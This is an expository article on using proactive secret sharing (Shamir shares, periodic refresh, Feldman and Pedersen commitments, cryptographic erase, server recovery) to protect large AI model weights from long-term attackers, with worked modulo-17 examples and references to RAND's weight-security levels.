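# Proactive secret sharing for protecting large model weights against long-term attackers

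## Model weights, persistent attackers and secret sharing

Proactive secret sharing is a cryptographic method for keeping data secret over a long time. The owner splits the data into pieces, called shares, and gives one to each of several servers. A thief who steals fewer than a set number of shares learns nothing about the data. The servers regularly replace their shares with new ones, so a thief cannot combine shares stolen before and after a replacement. Cryptographers developed the method in the 1990s, mainly for short secrets such as signing keys. The weights of a large AI model are harder to protect this way because they take up around a trillion bytes, and the owner normally has to reassemble all of them to run the model.

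### Model weights and the cost of losing them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of parameters that represent the model's knowledge; the largest models now have more than a trillion. The weights are the expensive part of a model, though running it also takes program code and a description of its architecture, meaning how the numbers connect.

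*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US nonprofit research organization RAND, is built around the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running a stolen copy. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words).

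The owner of a stolen password can change it, but the owner of stolen weights has no comparable remedy. The thief's copy works as well as the original without any connection to the owner, and the thief can duplicate it at will. The owner also loses every control that depends on offering the model as a service. Anthropic, for instance, could ban accounts that misused its Claude models because, as CBS News explains, those models run on a closed system that the company oversees. Someone who holds the weights has no account to ban. Microsoft and NVIDIA make the same point about open-weight models, which anyone can download. They say that holders can alter or remove the safety behavior and that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable", as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). The same is true of stolen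 weights.

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The damage shrinks only as newer models overtake the stolen one, and the victim has no good way to speed that up.

Companies that keep their weights secret tend to keep the file size secret too, so an open model is a better guide to size. Mistral (2026), a French AI company, lists 1.05 trillion parameters for its Large 4 model, plus a small component for images. At one byte per parameter, that comes to about 1.05 terabytes (TB). The official version in FP8, a format that uses eight bits per number, takes up more than 1 TB, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). A smaller variant needs about 610 gigabytes (GB),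 and volunteers have compressed the model to 298 GB by using fewer bits per number. The model activates only 52 billion parameters for any one fragment of text, but the active ones vary, so whoever runs it has to store all the parameters.

Large 4 serves only as a measure of size here, since securing individual copies of a public model is pointless. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026, going by the date of *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). All calculations from here on assume a round 1 TB, or 10¹² bytes.

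RAND considers the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because a terabyte leaving a network is easier to notice than a password. A patient attacker weakens that advantage by copying the weights slowly. Spread over three years, 1 TB amounts to about 11 kilobytes per second, not much more than an uncompressed telephone call. The attacker also doesn't need a data center to run the stolen model. Spider's Web reports that a compressed version of Large 4 ran at about 15 tokens per second on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory.

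### Who the attackers are

The usual vocabulary for these attackers also comes from RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity". Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes the classes as running from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced nation-state operations (Irregular is the security firm of Dan Lahav, a co-author of the RAND report). The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting at the weights, including unpatched software, stolen passwords, bribery, tampered equipment from a supplier, armed break-in and military takeover. With the experts' help, they scored each vector's feasibility for each class from 1 to 5. Eight of the 38 are probably out of reach for the three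 weaker classes but feasible for one or both of the stronger two.

They used this to derive five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against the attacker class with the same number, so SL3 should hold against the third class and SL5 against the most capable states.

The RAND report's most important observation for a secret that must last for years is that most advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders, often states, who settle into a network and stay) go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts added that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of never became public. A defender therefore cannot wait for an alarm before acting. The feasibility scores capture little of this, since each one rates a single operation against an average technology company. RAND notes that when many attempts are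 likely, the chance that one succeeds is higher than the score suggests, which may matter more than the scores themselves over the life of a valuable model.

RAND has since filled in parts of the framework with two reports. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls for the middle level, to protect against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors, and the researchers think an organization could put them in place within six to 12 months. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built facilities for running trained models at the top level, with strict partitions between systems and "data diodes", links that carry data in only one direction. Outside RAND, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the same level, which it describes as a posture that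 "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most cyber-capable institutions".

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also extends the framework to the know-how behind AI systems and identifies 44 attack vectors. This know-how sits in code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation. Weights, by contrast, are a single digital artifact that no engineer can memorize. Secret sharing is an option for weights partly because an owner can split such an artifact into pieces and store them in different places.

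### Shamir's scheme

Adi Shamir's secret-sharing scheme, published in 1979, divides a secret into shares held by *n* servers. Any *t* + 1 shares rebuild the secret, and *t* or fewer reveal nothing about it. Cutting the weights file into plain chunks would be less secure, because anyone who stole a chunk would have a readable part of the model.

A toy example shows the whole mechanism. Take three servers and *t* = 1, so that any two servers can rebuild the secret and any one alone is helpless. The secret is the number 5. All arithmetic is modulo 17, which means that after every step one divides by 17 and keeps the remainder, so that only the numbers 0 to 16 exist. The dealer, as cryptographers call whoever splits the secret, draws a random number from 0 to 16. Say it is 3. The dealer then writes down the polynomial

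*f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* (mod 17),

a straight line whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. Server 1 receives *f*(1) = 8, server 2 receives *f*(2) = 11 and server 3 receives *f*(3) = 14. The dealer erases the line and the secret.

Two points determine a line, so any two servers can work back to its value at zero:

- Servers 1 and 2: 2·8 − 11 = 5.
- Servers 2 and 3: 3·11 − 2·14 = 5.
- Servers 1 and 3: (3·8 − 14) / 2 = 5.

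(Division by 2 modulo 17 means multiplication by 9, since 2·9 = 18 leaves remainder 1. Here it gives the same answer as ordinary division.)

Suppose an attacker breaks into server 1 and finds the share 8. If the secret were 0, the dealer's random number must have been 8. If the secret were 12, it must have been 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, and 25 leaves remainder 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits the stolen share with exactly one random number, 8 minus the secret, modulo 17. The dealer was equally likely to draw any of these numbers, so each secret is exactly as likely as it was before the theft. An attacker who stores encrypted files may be able to read them if someone later breaks the cipher, but no future computer could recover the secret from a single share.

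The guarantee depends on details that can seem minor. For instance, the dealer must allow the random number to be 0; otherwise the attacker on server 1 could rule out 8 as the secret. The arithmetic must also be modular. With ordinary whole numbers, server 2 would hold 11, and an attacker there could tell that the secret is odd because 11 equals the secret plus twice the random number.

For larger *t* the dealer uses a polynomial with more random terms,

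*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₜ*x*ᵗ,

where *s* is the secret. Any *t* + 1 points pin this curve down, whereas *t* points fit every possible *s* equally well.

A model's weights are too large to share as one number between 0 and 16, but the dealer can split the file into small secrets and share each one separately. Bytes are a convenient unit because the arithmetic can use a number system of exactly 256 elements, which allows up to 255 servers. Every byte needs fresh random numbers. If the dealer reused them for two secrets, any server could subtract one of its two shares from the other and learn the difference between the secrets. A 1 TB file needs a trillion separate sharings, and each server's share is as long as the file itself, so three servers store 3 TB in total.

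### Thefts that add up

The guarantee covers an attacker who gets at most *t* shares, and if the shares never change, that limit applies over the whole life of the secret. Suppose the attacker copies the share 8 from server 1 this year. The administrators discover the intrusion, reinstall the machine and close the hole, but the attacker still has the copy. Three years later the same attacker gets into server 3 by another route, copies the share 14 and computes the secret, (3·8 − 14) / 2 = 5. The attacker never controlled more than one server at a time, and the administrators may have done everything right.

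Adding servers and raising the threshold only delay an attacker, who keeps every share already stolen. If intruders go unnoticed for years, the owner cannot know how many shares they have. To solve this, the servers refresh their shares by replacing them all with new shares of the same secret, without rebuilding it, and erasing the old ones.

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (1991), by Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung, introduced the attacker that refresh is meant to stop. The paper studies networks in which faults move between machines like a virus. Some machines are compromised while others recover, and over a long enough time every machine may have been compromised at least once. Cryptographers call such an attacker a mobile adversary. To define this precisely for secret sharing, they divide time into epochs, each running from one refresh to the next. A mobile adversary may eventually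 compromise every server, but at most *t* in any one epoch.

With three servers, *t* = 1 and monthly epochs, the adversary might compromise server 1 in January, server 3 in February and server 2 in March, then continue with one server a month for the rest of the year. The adversary would have twelve shares but could not reconstruct the secret, because no two shares come from the same epoch. Refreshing the shares therefore replaces a limit on the total number of thefts with a limit on their rate, which defenders can still hope to influence even if they detect few intrusions.

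The scheme still assumes that an attacker can compromise at most *t* servers per epoch, and several of RAND's vectors could violate that assumption. A flaw in software that all the servers run, a compromised supplier, or a bribed administrator with access to every machine could give an attacker *t* + 1 shares in an afternoon. A shorter epoch does little against these attacks, so the servers need different software, different staff and preferably different sites. A server where an intruder remains undetected also counts toward the limit in every epoch, not just the first.

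Secrecy is only half of what the owner wants. The owner must also be able to recover the secret, and an attacker can destroy that ability without learning anything. In the toy example, someone who wipes two of the three servers has at no point seen the number 5, but the one remaining share cannot rebuild it. The two goals pull against each other. With five servers the choices are these:

| *t* | Shares needed to rebuild | Shares a thief may hold without learning anything | Shares the owner can lose and still rebuild |
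|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

If the same *t* servers may both leak and lose their shares, the remaining *n* − *t* servers must number at least *t* + 1. So *n* must be at least 2*t* + 1, which means at least three servers for *t* = 1 and five for *t* = 2.

False shares do more harm than missing ones. If server 3 submits 13 instead of 14, servers 1 and 2 together still compute 5, but servers 1 and 3 get 14, and servers 2 and 3 get 7. At least one server must be lying or broken, but nobody can tell which from these three results. A fourth honest server would make it possible to identify the false share, since the other three points would lie on one line. Alternatively, anyone can check a submitted share against a commitment, a short value published in advance that fixes the share without revealing it.

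Leaking model weights is worse than losing them, because an owner can restore a lost file from a backup but cannot undo a leak. However, keeping a backup can make a leak more likely. RAND includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data in its list of 38 attack vectors.

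## How the shares are refreshed

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) simplified a protocol that Ostrovsky and Yung had published in 1991 to show how servers can refresh their shares without any of them learning the secret. Smith believes that the 1995 scheme was the first complete one and gave proactive secret sharing its name, and found its core technique in many later schemes (*Long-Term Secure Archival Using Proactively Secret-Shared Datastores*, 2024).

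If every server adds its share of one secret to its share of another, the results are shares of the two secrets' sum. To refresh their shares, the servers share the number zero among themselves, and each adds its share of zero to the share it already holds. This changes the shares but not the secret, since adding zero leaves it the same.

### Adding shares of zero

The three servers in the modulo-17 example hold the shares 8, 11 and 14, which lie on the line 5 + 3*x*. A sharing of zero is a line whose value at *x* = 0 is zero, such as 6*x*. Its values for the three servers are 6, 12 and 1 (18 leaves remainder 1). Adding them to the old shares gives 14, 6 and 15, which lie on the line 5 + 9*x*. Servers 1 and 2 can still rebuild the secret by computing 2·14 − 6 = 22, which leaves remainder 5.

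No single server should choose the 6. An intruder there would know exactly how every share had changed, and could bring a share stolen earlier from another server up to date. Each server therefore draws its own sharing of zero, and the servers add them all:

1. Each server draws *t* random numbers and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial with no constant term. For *t* = 1 this is a line through zero.
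2. It computes the polynomial's value for every server and sends each value privately to the server concerned.
3. Each server adds all the values meant for it, including its own, to its old share.
4. It erases everything it used except the new share.

Suppose the servers draw the lines 2*x*, 9*x* and 12*x*. The slopes add up to 23, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 17, so the lines sum to 6*x*.

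| | For server 1 | For server 2 | For server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 draws 2*x* | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Server 2 draws 9*x* | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Server 3 draws 12*x* | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Total (mod 17) | 6 | 12 | 1 |
| Old share | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| New share | 14 | 6 | 15 |

The servers refresh the shares without the dealer and without ever assembling the secret in one place. For a file of model weights, they repeat the procedure for every byte, using fresh random numbers each time.

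The servers also have to refresh their shares together. If server 2 misses the refresh and keeps its old share, 11, combining it with server 1's new share, 14, gives the wrong secret: 2·14 − 11 = 17, which is 0 modulo 17. Herzberg and colleagues therefore assume that all servers have a common clock and that their messages arrive promptly.

### Why old and new shares do not combine

Suppose an attacker steals server 1's share, 8, before the refresh and server 2's share, 6, after it. The usual formula gives 2·8 − 6 = 10, which is not the secret. This alone doesn't prove the refresh protects the secret, because the attacker knows about the refresh and may try a better formula.

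No formula can recover the secret from the two stolen numbers, because they fit every possible secret. If the secret is 5, the original line had slope 3 and the refresh added 6. If it is 0, the original slope was 8 and the refresh added 12. If it is 12, the original slope was 13 and the refresh added 1. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one combination of original slope and update, and all the combinations were equally likely, so the attacker knows no more about the secret than before the first theft.

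The same argument holds for any *t*. The update polynomial has *t* random coefficients, and adding a uniformly random number to any other number, modulo 17, gives a uniformly random result unrelated to the original. After the refresh, every coefficient except the secret is therefore new, as if the dealer had shared the secret again from scratch. An attacker with *t* shares from each epoch has *t* points on each of several curves, which are unrelated except that they all pass through the secret. The *t* points on any one curve fit every possible secret equally well.

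Herzberg and colleagues state this as a theorem that holds against unlimited computing power, but only if the update messages are perfectly secret. In practice the servers encrypt them, so the guarantee depends on the encryption. An attacker who records the encrypted messages and breaks the cipher 15 years later will learn that the total update was 6*x*. Server 2's update was therefore 12, so its old share was 6 − 12, or 11 modulo 17. Combining that with server 1's old share of 8 gives the secret, 2·8 − 11 = 5. Shamir's protection against future computers therefore fails if the attacker has both the stolen shares and the recorded refresh traffic.

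If servers kept the same decryption keys, an attacker could collect them over time, as with shares. An attacker who stole the keys of servers 1 and 2 in different epochs could then read enough messages in every later refresh to work out all three lines. Each server therefore needs new keys in every epoch. In Herzberg and colleagues' scheme, each server announces its new public key in a message signed with its old private key. A thief with the old private key could announce a false replacement, but the real server would announce one too, and two validly signed announcements would prove to everyone that someone had compromised the server.

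*Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication* (Falk, Noble and Rabin, 2023) points out that an attacker could keep doing this to stall the system, though not to learn the secret. It suggests giving each server a small signing device, such as a YubiKey. An intruder who controlled the server could make the device sign things but could not copy its key.

### Catching a false sharing of zero

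So far the servers have followed the rules, even when an intruder was reading their data. But an intruder who controls server 3 could make it send out values of 12*x* + 4 instead of 12*x*. The new shares would then be 1, 10 and 2. Any two servers would compute the secret as 9 instead of 5, so comparing results would not reveal the error. By then the servers would have erased the old shares, which gave the correct secret. Only the intruder would know to subtract 4 to recover it, and could demand a ransom for that information.

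To prevent this, the servers use verifiable secret sharing, which lets each recipient check that their share belongs to a valid sharing. Herzberg and colleagues do this with commitments and describe two kinds, one by Paul Feldman and one by Torben Pedersen.

To illustrate Feldman's method with small numbers, the servers could agree on 8 and 103. Powers of 8 modulo 103 repeat every 17 steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-17 arithmetic as the shares. Server 3 broadcasts 8¹² = 81 as a commitment to its slope, 12. Server 2 receives 7 and computes 8⁷ = 72. Because its value should be twice the slope, server 2 compares 72 with the square of the commitment, 81², which is also 72. If server 3 had sent 11, the value from the false line, server 2 would have computed 8¹¹ = 23 and detected the mismatch.

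For larger *t*, the sender broadcasts one commitment per coefficient, *C*₁ to *C*ₜ, each of which is the base *g* raised to that coefficient. Server *j* accepts the value *u* if

*g*ᵘ = *C*₁^*j* · *C*₂^(*j*²) · … · *C*ₜ^(*j*ᵗ).

The right-hand side has no factor for a constant term, so the values can satisfy the equation at every server only if they all come from the same polynomial and that polynomial equals zero at *x* = 0.

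The commitment 81 hides the slope only if nobody can work out which power of 8 it is. Finding that power is called the discrete logarithm problem. With 17 possibilities, anyone can try them all, but for numbers hundreds of digits long, no known method is fast enough on an ordinary computer. Smith notes that a large quantum computer could solve the problem. Broadcast commitments are easy to record, and an attacker who recovered the coefficients from them would know the updates and could link shares from different epochs without breaking the encryption.

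Another weakness of Feldman's method is that the dealer has to broadcast *g*ˢ when first sharing the secret *s*. For a signing key this is often harmless, because the matching public key already reveals *g*ˢ. If the secret were one byte of a weights file, an attacker could recover it by computing the result for all 256 possible values and finding the match. Larger blocks prevent this search but still let an attacker confirm a correct guess about a block's contents.

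Pedersen's method removes both leaks by mixing a second random number into each commitment. Suppose the second base is 9. To commit to the slope 12, server 3 draws the random number 5 and broadcasts 8¹² · 9⁵ = 61. The slope 0 with the random number 7 also gives 61, because 9⁷ = 61. Every other possible slope gives 61 with exactly one random number, so the commitment reveals nothing about the slope, however powerful the attacker's computer.

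Server 3 must now send server 2 a second value, 2·5 = 10, alongside the 7. Server 2 computes 8⁷ · 9¹⁰ = 13 and compares it with 61², which is also 13.

Pedersen's commitments keep the numbers secret even if someone discovers that 9 is 8⁶, but that person can then find several pairs of numbers that fit the same commitment and use them to pass off a false sharing. Smith explains that no commitment scheme can unconditionally guarantee both secrecy and protection against cheating, and argues that long-term storage should favor secrecy. An attacker can record a commitment and wait decades for a better computer, whereas a cheating server has to break the scheme while the others still rely on it. The servers can switch to a new scheme before that becomes realistic. Pedersen's commitments are also more practical for large files in the version from *Efficient Proactive Secret Sharing for Large Data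 via Concise Vector Commitments* (Geihs, Schabhüser and Buchmann, 2019), where one commitment covers many blocks.

### What happens to a cheating server

Some misbehavior is visible to everyone, such as a missing message, a wrong epoch number or two conflicting messages from one server. A false value is harder to deal with because each server encrypts the values it sends, so only the recipient can detect the problem, and the recipient may be accusing the sender falsely.

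Herzberg and colleagues resolve disputes between servers with public accusations. Suppose server 2 claims that server 3 sent it a false value. Server 3 must publish the value and the random data used to encrypt it. The other servers repeat the encryption with server 2's public key, compare the result with the message server 3 originally broadcast, and check the value against the commitment. If both checks succeed, server 2 made a false accusation; otherwise server 3 cheated. Publishing the value gives the attacker no new information, because the attacker controls one of the two servers and has already seen it.

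All honest servers end up with the same list of cheats and leave out the cheats' contributions. Without server 3's line, the update in the example is 2*x* + 9*x* = 11*x*. The new shares are 2, 16 and 13, and the secret is 2·2 − 16 = −12, which is 5 modulo 17. Server 3 can still get a valid new share, since the other two sent it values as usual.

In Geihs and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, when machines cheat, the servers identify and reboot them, restore their shares and start the refresh again from the beginning. Starting over takes little work for a short key but could take a great deal for a terabyte, so a practical system should refresh the file in sections that can fail separately.

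Both approaches assume that the servers have a broadcast channel on which everyone receives the same message. Without one, a dishonest participant could send different commitments to different servers, each consistent with the value that server received. Smith points out that building such a channel from ordinary network links is difficult when some participants are malicious, because the servers have to compare the messages they received to find out who sent what.

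The servers also alert the system's administrators, who are supposed to remove the intruder by rebooting the machine with clean software. Herzberg and colleagues assume that the reboot happens immediately and removes the intruder. Smith considers this unrealistic because an operator may not notice an intruder, may not know how to remove one, or may be the attacker. One alternative is to move the shares to new servers, which requires a different kind of refresh called resharing.

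Herzberg and colleagues claim that, with these checks, the secret stays intact and confidential even if up to *t* servers misbehave arbitrarily during the refresh. The secrecy now depends on the encryption, and Feldman's commitments leave *g*ˢ public. A majority of the servers must be honest throughout.

### Intruders who are present during a refresh

An intruder who is on server 1 while it refreshes sees both the old share, 8, and the new one, 14. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count such a server toward the limit of *t* compromised servers in both epochs.

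Falk and colleagues give a further reason, which is that an intruder who watches the refresh also sees the messages. This makes the attack slightly more powerful than breaking into the same server once before the refresh and once after it. In the example, the messages to server 1 contain the values 9 and 12. Each comes from a line through zero, so one value reveals the whole line. Combined with server 1's own 2*x*, these lines give the intruder the complete update, 6*x*, which the intruder can use to convert any server's old share into its new one, or the reverse. In general, an intruder on *t* servers learns the whole update polynomial. The secret stays safe only because the attacker has then reached the limit for both epochs and holds no other server's share to convert.

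Geihs and colleagues use this rule to define secrecy precisely, as a game. At the initial sharing and at every refresh, the adversary chooses which servers to control. The servers it controlled in the previous round and those it chooses now may include at most *t* different servers in total. If its choice would exceed this limit, it gets no servers. The scheme is secret if someone without access to the servers could have worked out everything the adversary learns.

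The proof compares the game played with the real file to the same game played with a file of zeros. The adversary sees at most *t* shares from each round, along with Pedersen-style commitments that reveal nothing about the file, so the two games look exactly alike to it. The proof also assumes channels that no eavesdropper can read.

In the earlier example, the attacker who moves from server 1 in January to server 3 in February learns nothing only if the first intrusion ends before the refresh. If it continues through the refresh, the attacker also gets server 1's new share, 14. After stealing server 3's share, 15, the attacker can compute the secret as (3·14 − 15) / 2 = 27 / 2, which is 5 modulo 17.

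An attacker who is inside a different server at each monthly refresh exposes two shares in every epoch. To withstand this, the owner needs *t* = 2 and therefore at least five servers. Falk and colleagues make the general point that, against an attacker who strikes during every refresh, a fixed group of servers can tolerate only half as many simultaneous compromises as its threshold suggests. If the refresh hands the shares to an entirely different group, the compromises in each group count separately.

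A server can refresh its share of a signing key in moments, but a terabyte of model weights takes much longer to process and transmit. A server compromised during the refresh may count as compromised in both the period before it and the period after it.

### Erasing a terabyte

The refresh protects the secret only if the servers erase their old shares. If none of them does, an attacker who breaks into server 1 in June finds its shares from every month since January, including January's 8. In July the attacker breaks into server 3, finds its January share, 14, and computes the secret. *Pivot* (2026), which describes a proactive scheme for a different use of a shared key, warns of this attack and models erasure as an ideal operation that always works. Even one server's failure to erase can expose the secret. If the attacker stole the 8 in January and only server 3 kept its old shares, breaking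 into server 3 in July still gives the attacker the secret.

The servers must also erase the update messages. If server 1 has deleted its old share but still has the values 2, 9 and 12, an intruder can recover the old share by subtracting their sum from the new one: 14 − 23 = −9, which is 8 modulo 17. The servers must also erase the private keys that decrypt these messages, because the attacker may have recorded the encrypted messages on the network.

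Falk and colleagues have each server delete data twice during a refresh. The server deletes its old share after sending its messages and before receiving any. After computing its new share, it deletes the keys and everything else. This order works in their scheme because the new share consists entirely of parts received from other servers. In a scheme that refreshes by adding shares of zero, a server has to keep its old share until it has added the updates.

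Refreshing the shares of a 32-byte key takes little work, but each server's share of a 1 TB file is itself 1 TB. With three servers, each one also receives 2 TB of updates per refresh. Overwriting an old share does not reliably destroy it on a solid-state drive, since the drive usually writes new data to other cells and clears the old ones later. Copies may also remain in backups, snapshots and temporary files after the server has deleted its old share.

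A better approach is never to store a readable share on disk. At the start of each epoch, the server generates a random 32-byte key, and it stores its share encrypted with that key. During the refresh, it decrypts each block of the file in memory, adds the updates as they arrive, encrypts the result with the next epoch's key and writes it to disk. After the last block, the server destroys the old key, which makes anything left of the old share unreadable, including copies in backups. The server therefore has to reliably erase only the 32-byte key and whatever passed through its memory.

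Security specialists call this cryptographic erase. The current US guideline, Chandramouli and Hibbard's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), covers it. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute that published the guideline, the latest revision widens the range of keys that organizations may use for cryptographic erase, adds guidance on destroying them, and clarifies when organizations may use keys that someone else manages. That last option is risky for an owner of model weights, because if one outside service held the keys for all the servers, an intruder there could undo the protection gained by keeping the servers separate.

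The key must be kept in memory or in a security chip that can reliably erase it. Storing it on an ordinary drive would recreate the original problem on a smaller scale. But if the chip fails in the middle of an epoch, the server's share is lost, just as if an attacker had wiped it. If the server crashes halfway through a refresh, it needs both the old key and the new one to continue.

Cryptographic erase also gives up some of Shamir's protection, because a thief who copies an encrypted share from a disk or backup can keep it in the hope that someone will break the cipher. Smith reports no remotely practical attack on full AES, the standard cipher, after more than 20 years of study, but nobody has proved that one is impossible. An owner who worries about attackers several decades from now should both encrypt the shares and physically destroy old drives.

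### Refresh without erasure

No server can prove to the others that it has erased its old share, because copying ordinary data leaves no trace in the original. In the preprint *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) ask whether a scheme could work without erasing old shares.

On ordinary computers, refreshing the shares cannot protect the secret from a long-term attacker if the servers cannot erase data. Each server keeps its entire history, so an attacker who breaks into *t* + 1 servers, one per epoch, obtains *t* + 1 complete histories. These include enough shares from the first epoch to rebuild the secret. A better refresh method would make no difference, because the owner could have rebuilt the secret from the same data in the first epoch.

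Cojocaru and colleagues show that servers with quantum computers do not need erasure, even if they exchange only ordinary messages. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied perfectly, and using it can destroy it. The first of the two tools in their construction is the one-shot signature, a scheme in which each secret key can sign at most one message (*Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model*, 2026). The signing key is a quantum state, but the key for checking signatures is ordinary data (*Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money*, 2026).

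The second tool is witness encryption, which *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) reviews as a building block. Witness encryption locks a message with a mathematical statement instead of a key, so that anyone who has a proof of the statement can open it. Cojocaru and colleagues need the extractable variant, in which anyone who can open the message must have such a proof.

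Together, the tools can substitute for deleting old shares. Roughly, a server could open its old share only by producing a particular signature, which it can no longer do once it has used its one-shot key to sign the move to the next epoch. An intruder who arrives later may find the old encrypted data but cannot open it.

This approach requires strong assumptions. *Conversable Quantum Fire in the Standard Model* credits Omri Shmueli and Mark Zhandry with the first one-shot signatures that do not depend on an idealized black box. Their construction relies on a strong form of indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart two that do the same thing. It also assumes that certain functions are very hard to reverse and that a well-known problem about noisy equations is hard to solve. Extractable witness encryption has even less support, because cryptographers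 have lacked an efficient construction or one based on well-studied assumptions. Each server would also need a quantum memory that can preserve its signing key until the next refresh. Anyone using proactive secret sharing to store model weights on today's machines therefore has to rely on erasure.

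## Restoring or removing a compromised server

Refreshing the shares makes a stolen share useless in later epochs, but it doesn't remove the intruder from the server. The owner can clean the server and give it a correct share again, or move the shares to a group of servers that excludes it. Cleaning keeps the same machines in service, but works only if the owner can delete everything the intruder left behind.

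### Cleaning a server and recovering its share

Proactive secret sharing depends on a reboot that reliably removes an intruder. As Falk and colleagues recount, Ostrovsky and Yung imagined in 1991 that each server would keep a clean copy of its program in read-only memory, and that trusted hardware would periodically restart the server from that copy. In Falk and colleagues' own model, every server reboots at the start of every refresh, whether or not anyone suspects an intruder. Schultz (2007) explains in *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* that waiting for signs of trouble is unsafe, because an attacker can let compromised servers behave correctly while trying to compromise the others, then collect the shares once it controls *t* + 1 servers.

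A reboot restores the program but not the data. If an intruder changed server 3's share from 14 to 13, the rebooted server would go on using 13. Herzberg and colleagues therefore have every server keep a list of fingerprints, one for each server's current share. With the powers of 8 modulo 103 from the earlier examples, the fingerprints of the shares 8, 11 and 14 are 8⁸ = 61, 8¹¹ = 23 and 8¹⁴ = 34. At each refresh, the servers broadcast their lists and use the version that the majority sent. Server 3's share would give 8¹³ = 30 instead of 34, which shows that the share needs to be replaced.

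Anyone who sees these fingerprints can compute 61² / 23 = 14 (modulo 103). This equals 8⁵, the same clue to the secret that Feldman's method reveals. The servers would therefore have to use Pedersen's commitments for a weights file.

Servers 1 and 2 could restore server 3's share by sending it their own shares, 8 and 11. Server 3 would then find 14 by extending the line, but it could also compute the secret. To prevent this, Herzberg and colleagues have servers 1 and 2 disguise their shares with random lines that are zero at *x* = 3, server 3's position.

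Suppose server 1 draws 4(*x* − 3) and server 2 draws 6(*x* − 3). The lines add up to 10(*x* − 3), which modulo 17 is 14 at server 1 and 7 at server 2. Server 1 adds 14 to its share of 8 and gets 22, or 5. Server 2 adds 7 to its share of 11 and gets 18, or 1. They encrypt the 5 and the 1 and send them to server 3, which extends the line through these two points to its own position and gets 2·1 − 5 = −3, or 14.

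At *x* = 0, the disguised line equals 2·5 − 1 = 9. Server 3 learns nothing about the real secret from this value because the slope of the disguise is random. The helpers don't learn server 3's share either, as long as no more than *t* of them pool their information. The full protocol adds commitments so that a compromised helper cannot send a false value undetected.

The recovered share is 14, the same value the intruder may have copied before the reboot, so the servers must refresh all the shares afterwards. In Herzberg and colleagues' protocol, the servers first replace their keys, then recover the lost share, then refresh all the shares. Until the recovery is complete, a group of three servers has no spare share, so losing server 1 or server 2 would lose the secret.

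### Proving that a new key is genuine

Recovery also depends on encryption that only server 3 can undo. If the attacker copied server 3's private decryption key before the reboot, they can record the two encrypted messages on the network, decrypt the 5 and the 1, and compute the share without breaking in again. If they also stole the signing key, they could pose as server 3.

The cleaned server therefore needs new keys, and it must prove to the other servers that those keys belong to it. In Herzberg and colleagues' method, the server signs its new key with its old one. If a thief with the old key does the same, the other servers can detect the thief, but they can't tell which new key is genuine.

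Falk and colleagues' signing device, whose key an intruder can use but not copy, solves only part of the problem. An intruder in control of server 3 could generate a stock of keys, have the device sign them all, and present one after the reboot. To rule this out, each server that wants to communicate with server 3 sends it a fresh challenge in every epoch:

1. Server 1 sends server 3 a long random number.
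2. Server 3, newly rebooted, generates a new pair of keys.
3. Its device signs a message made up of the server's name, the new public key and the random number.
4. Server 1 checks the signature with the device's verification key, which it keeps in read-only memory.

An intruder who left before the epoch began would have had to guess the random number in advance, and a 128-bit number, for example, has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. Falk and colleagues prove that if no intruder is on server 3 at the time, any key that server 1 accepts comes from server 3 in the current epoch, apart from a negligible chance of a lucky guess or a forged signature. If a trusted source publishes one unpredictable number per epoch, all the servers can use it as their challenge and save a round of messages.

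The owner now has to trust the devices and the lists of verification keys. Someone who steals a device can keep answering challenges until the other servers delete its key from their lists. Read-only memory protects those lists from intruders but makes them awkward to change.

Falk and colleagues compare several older remedies. In 1997, Canetti, Halevi and Herzberg proposed that the servers agree on each rebooted server's new key and sign it together with a signing key they hold in shares. This needs no special hardware, but every server has to communicate with every other. Zhou and colleagues suggested either a signing device with a counter that advances each epoch or an administrator who signs the new keys. Zhou and colleagues did not say how a rebooted server would prove its identity to the administrator. Since only a handful of servers might hold a company's weights, the administrator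 could read the new public key at the machine itself, but a bribed administrator could approve a false key.

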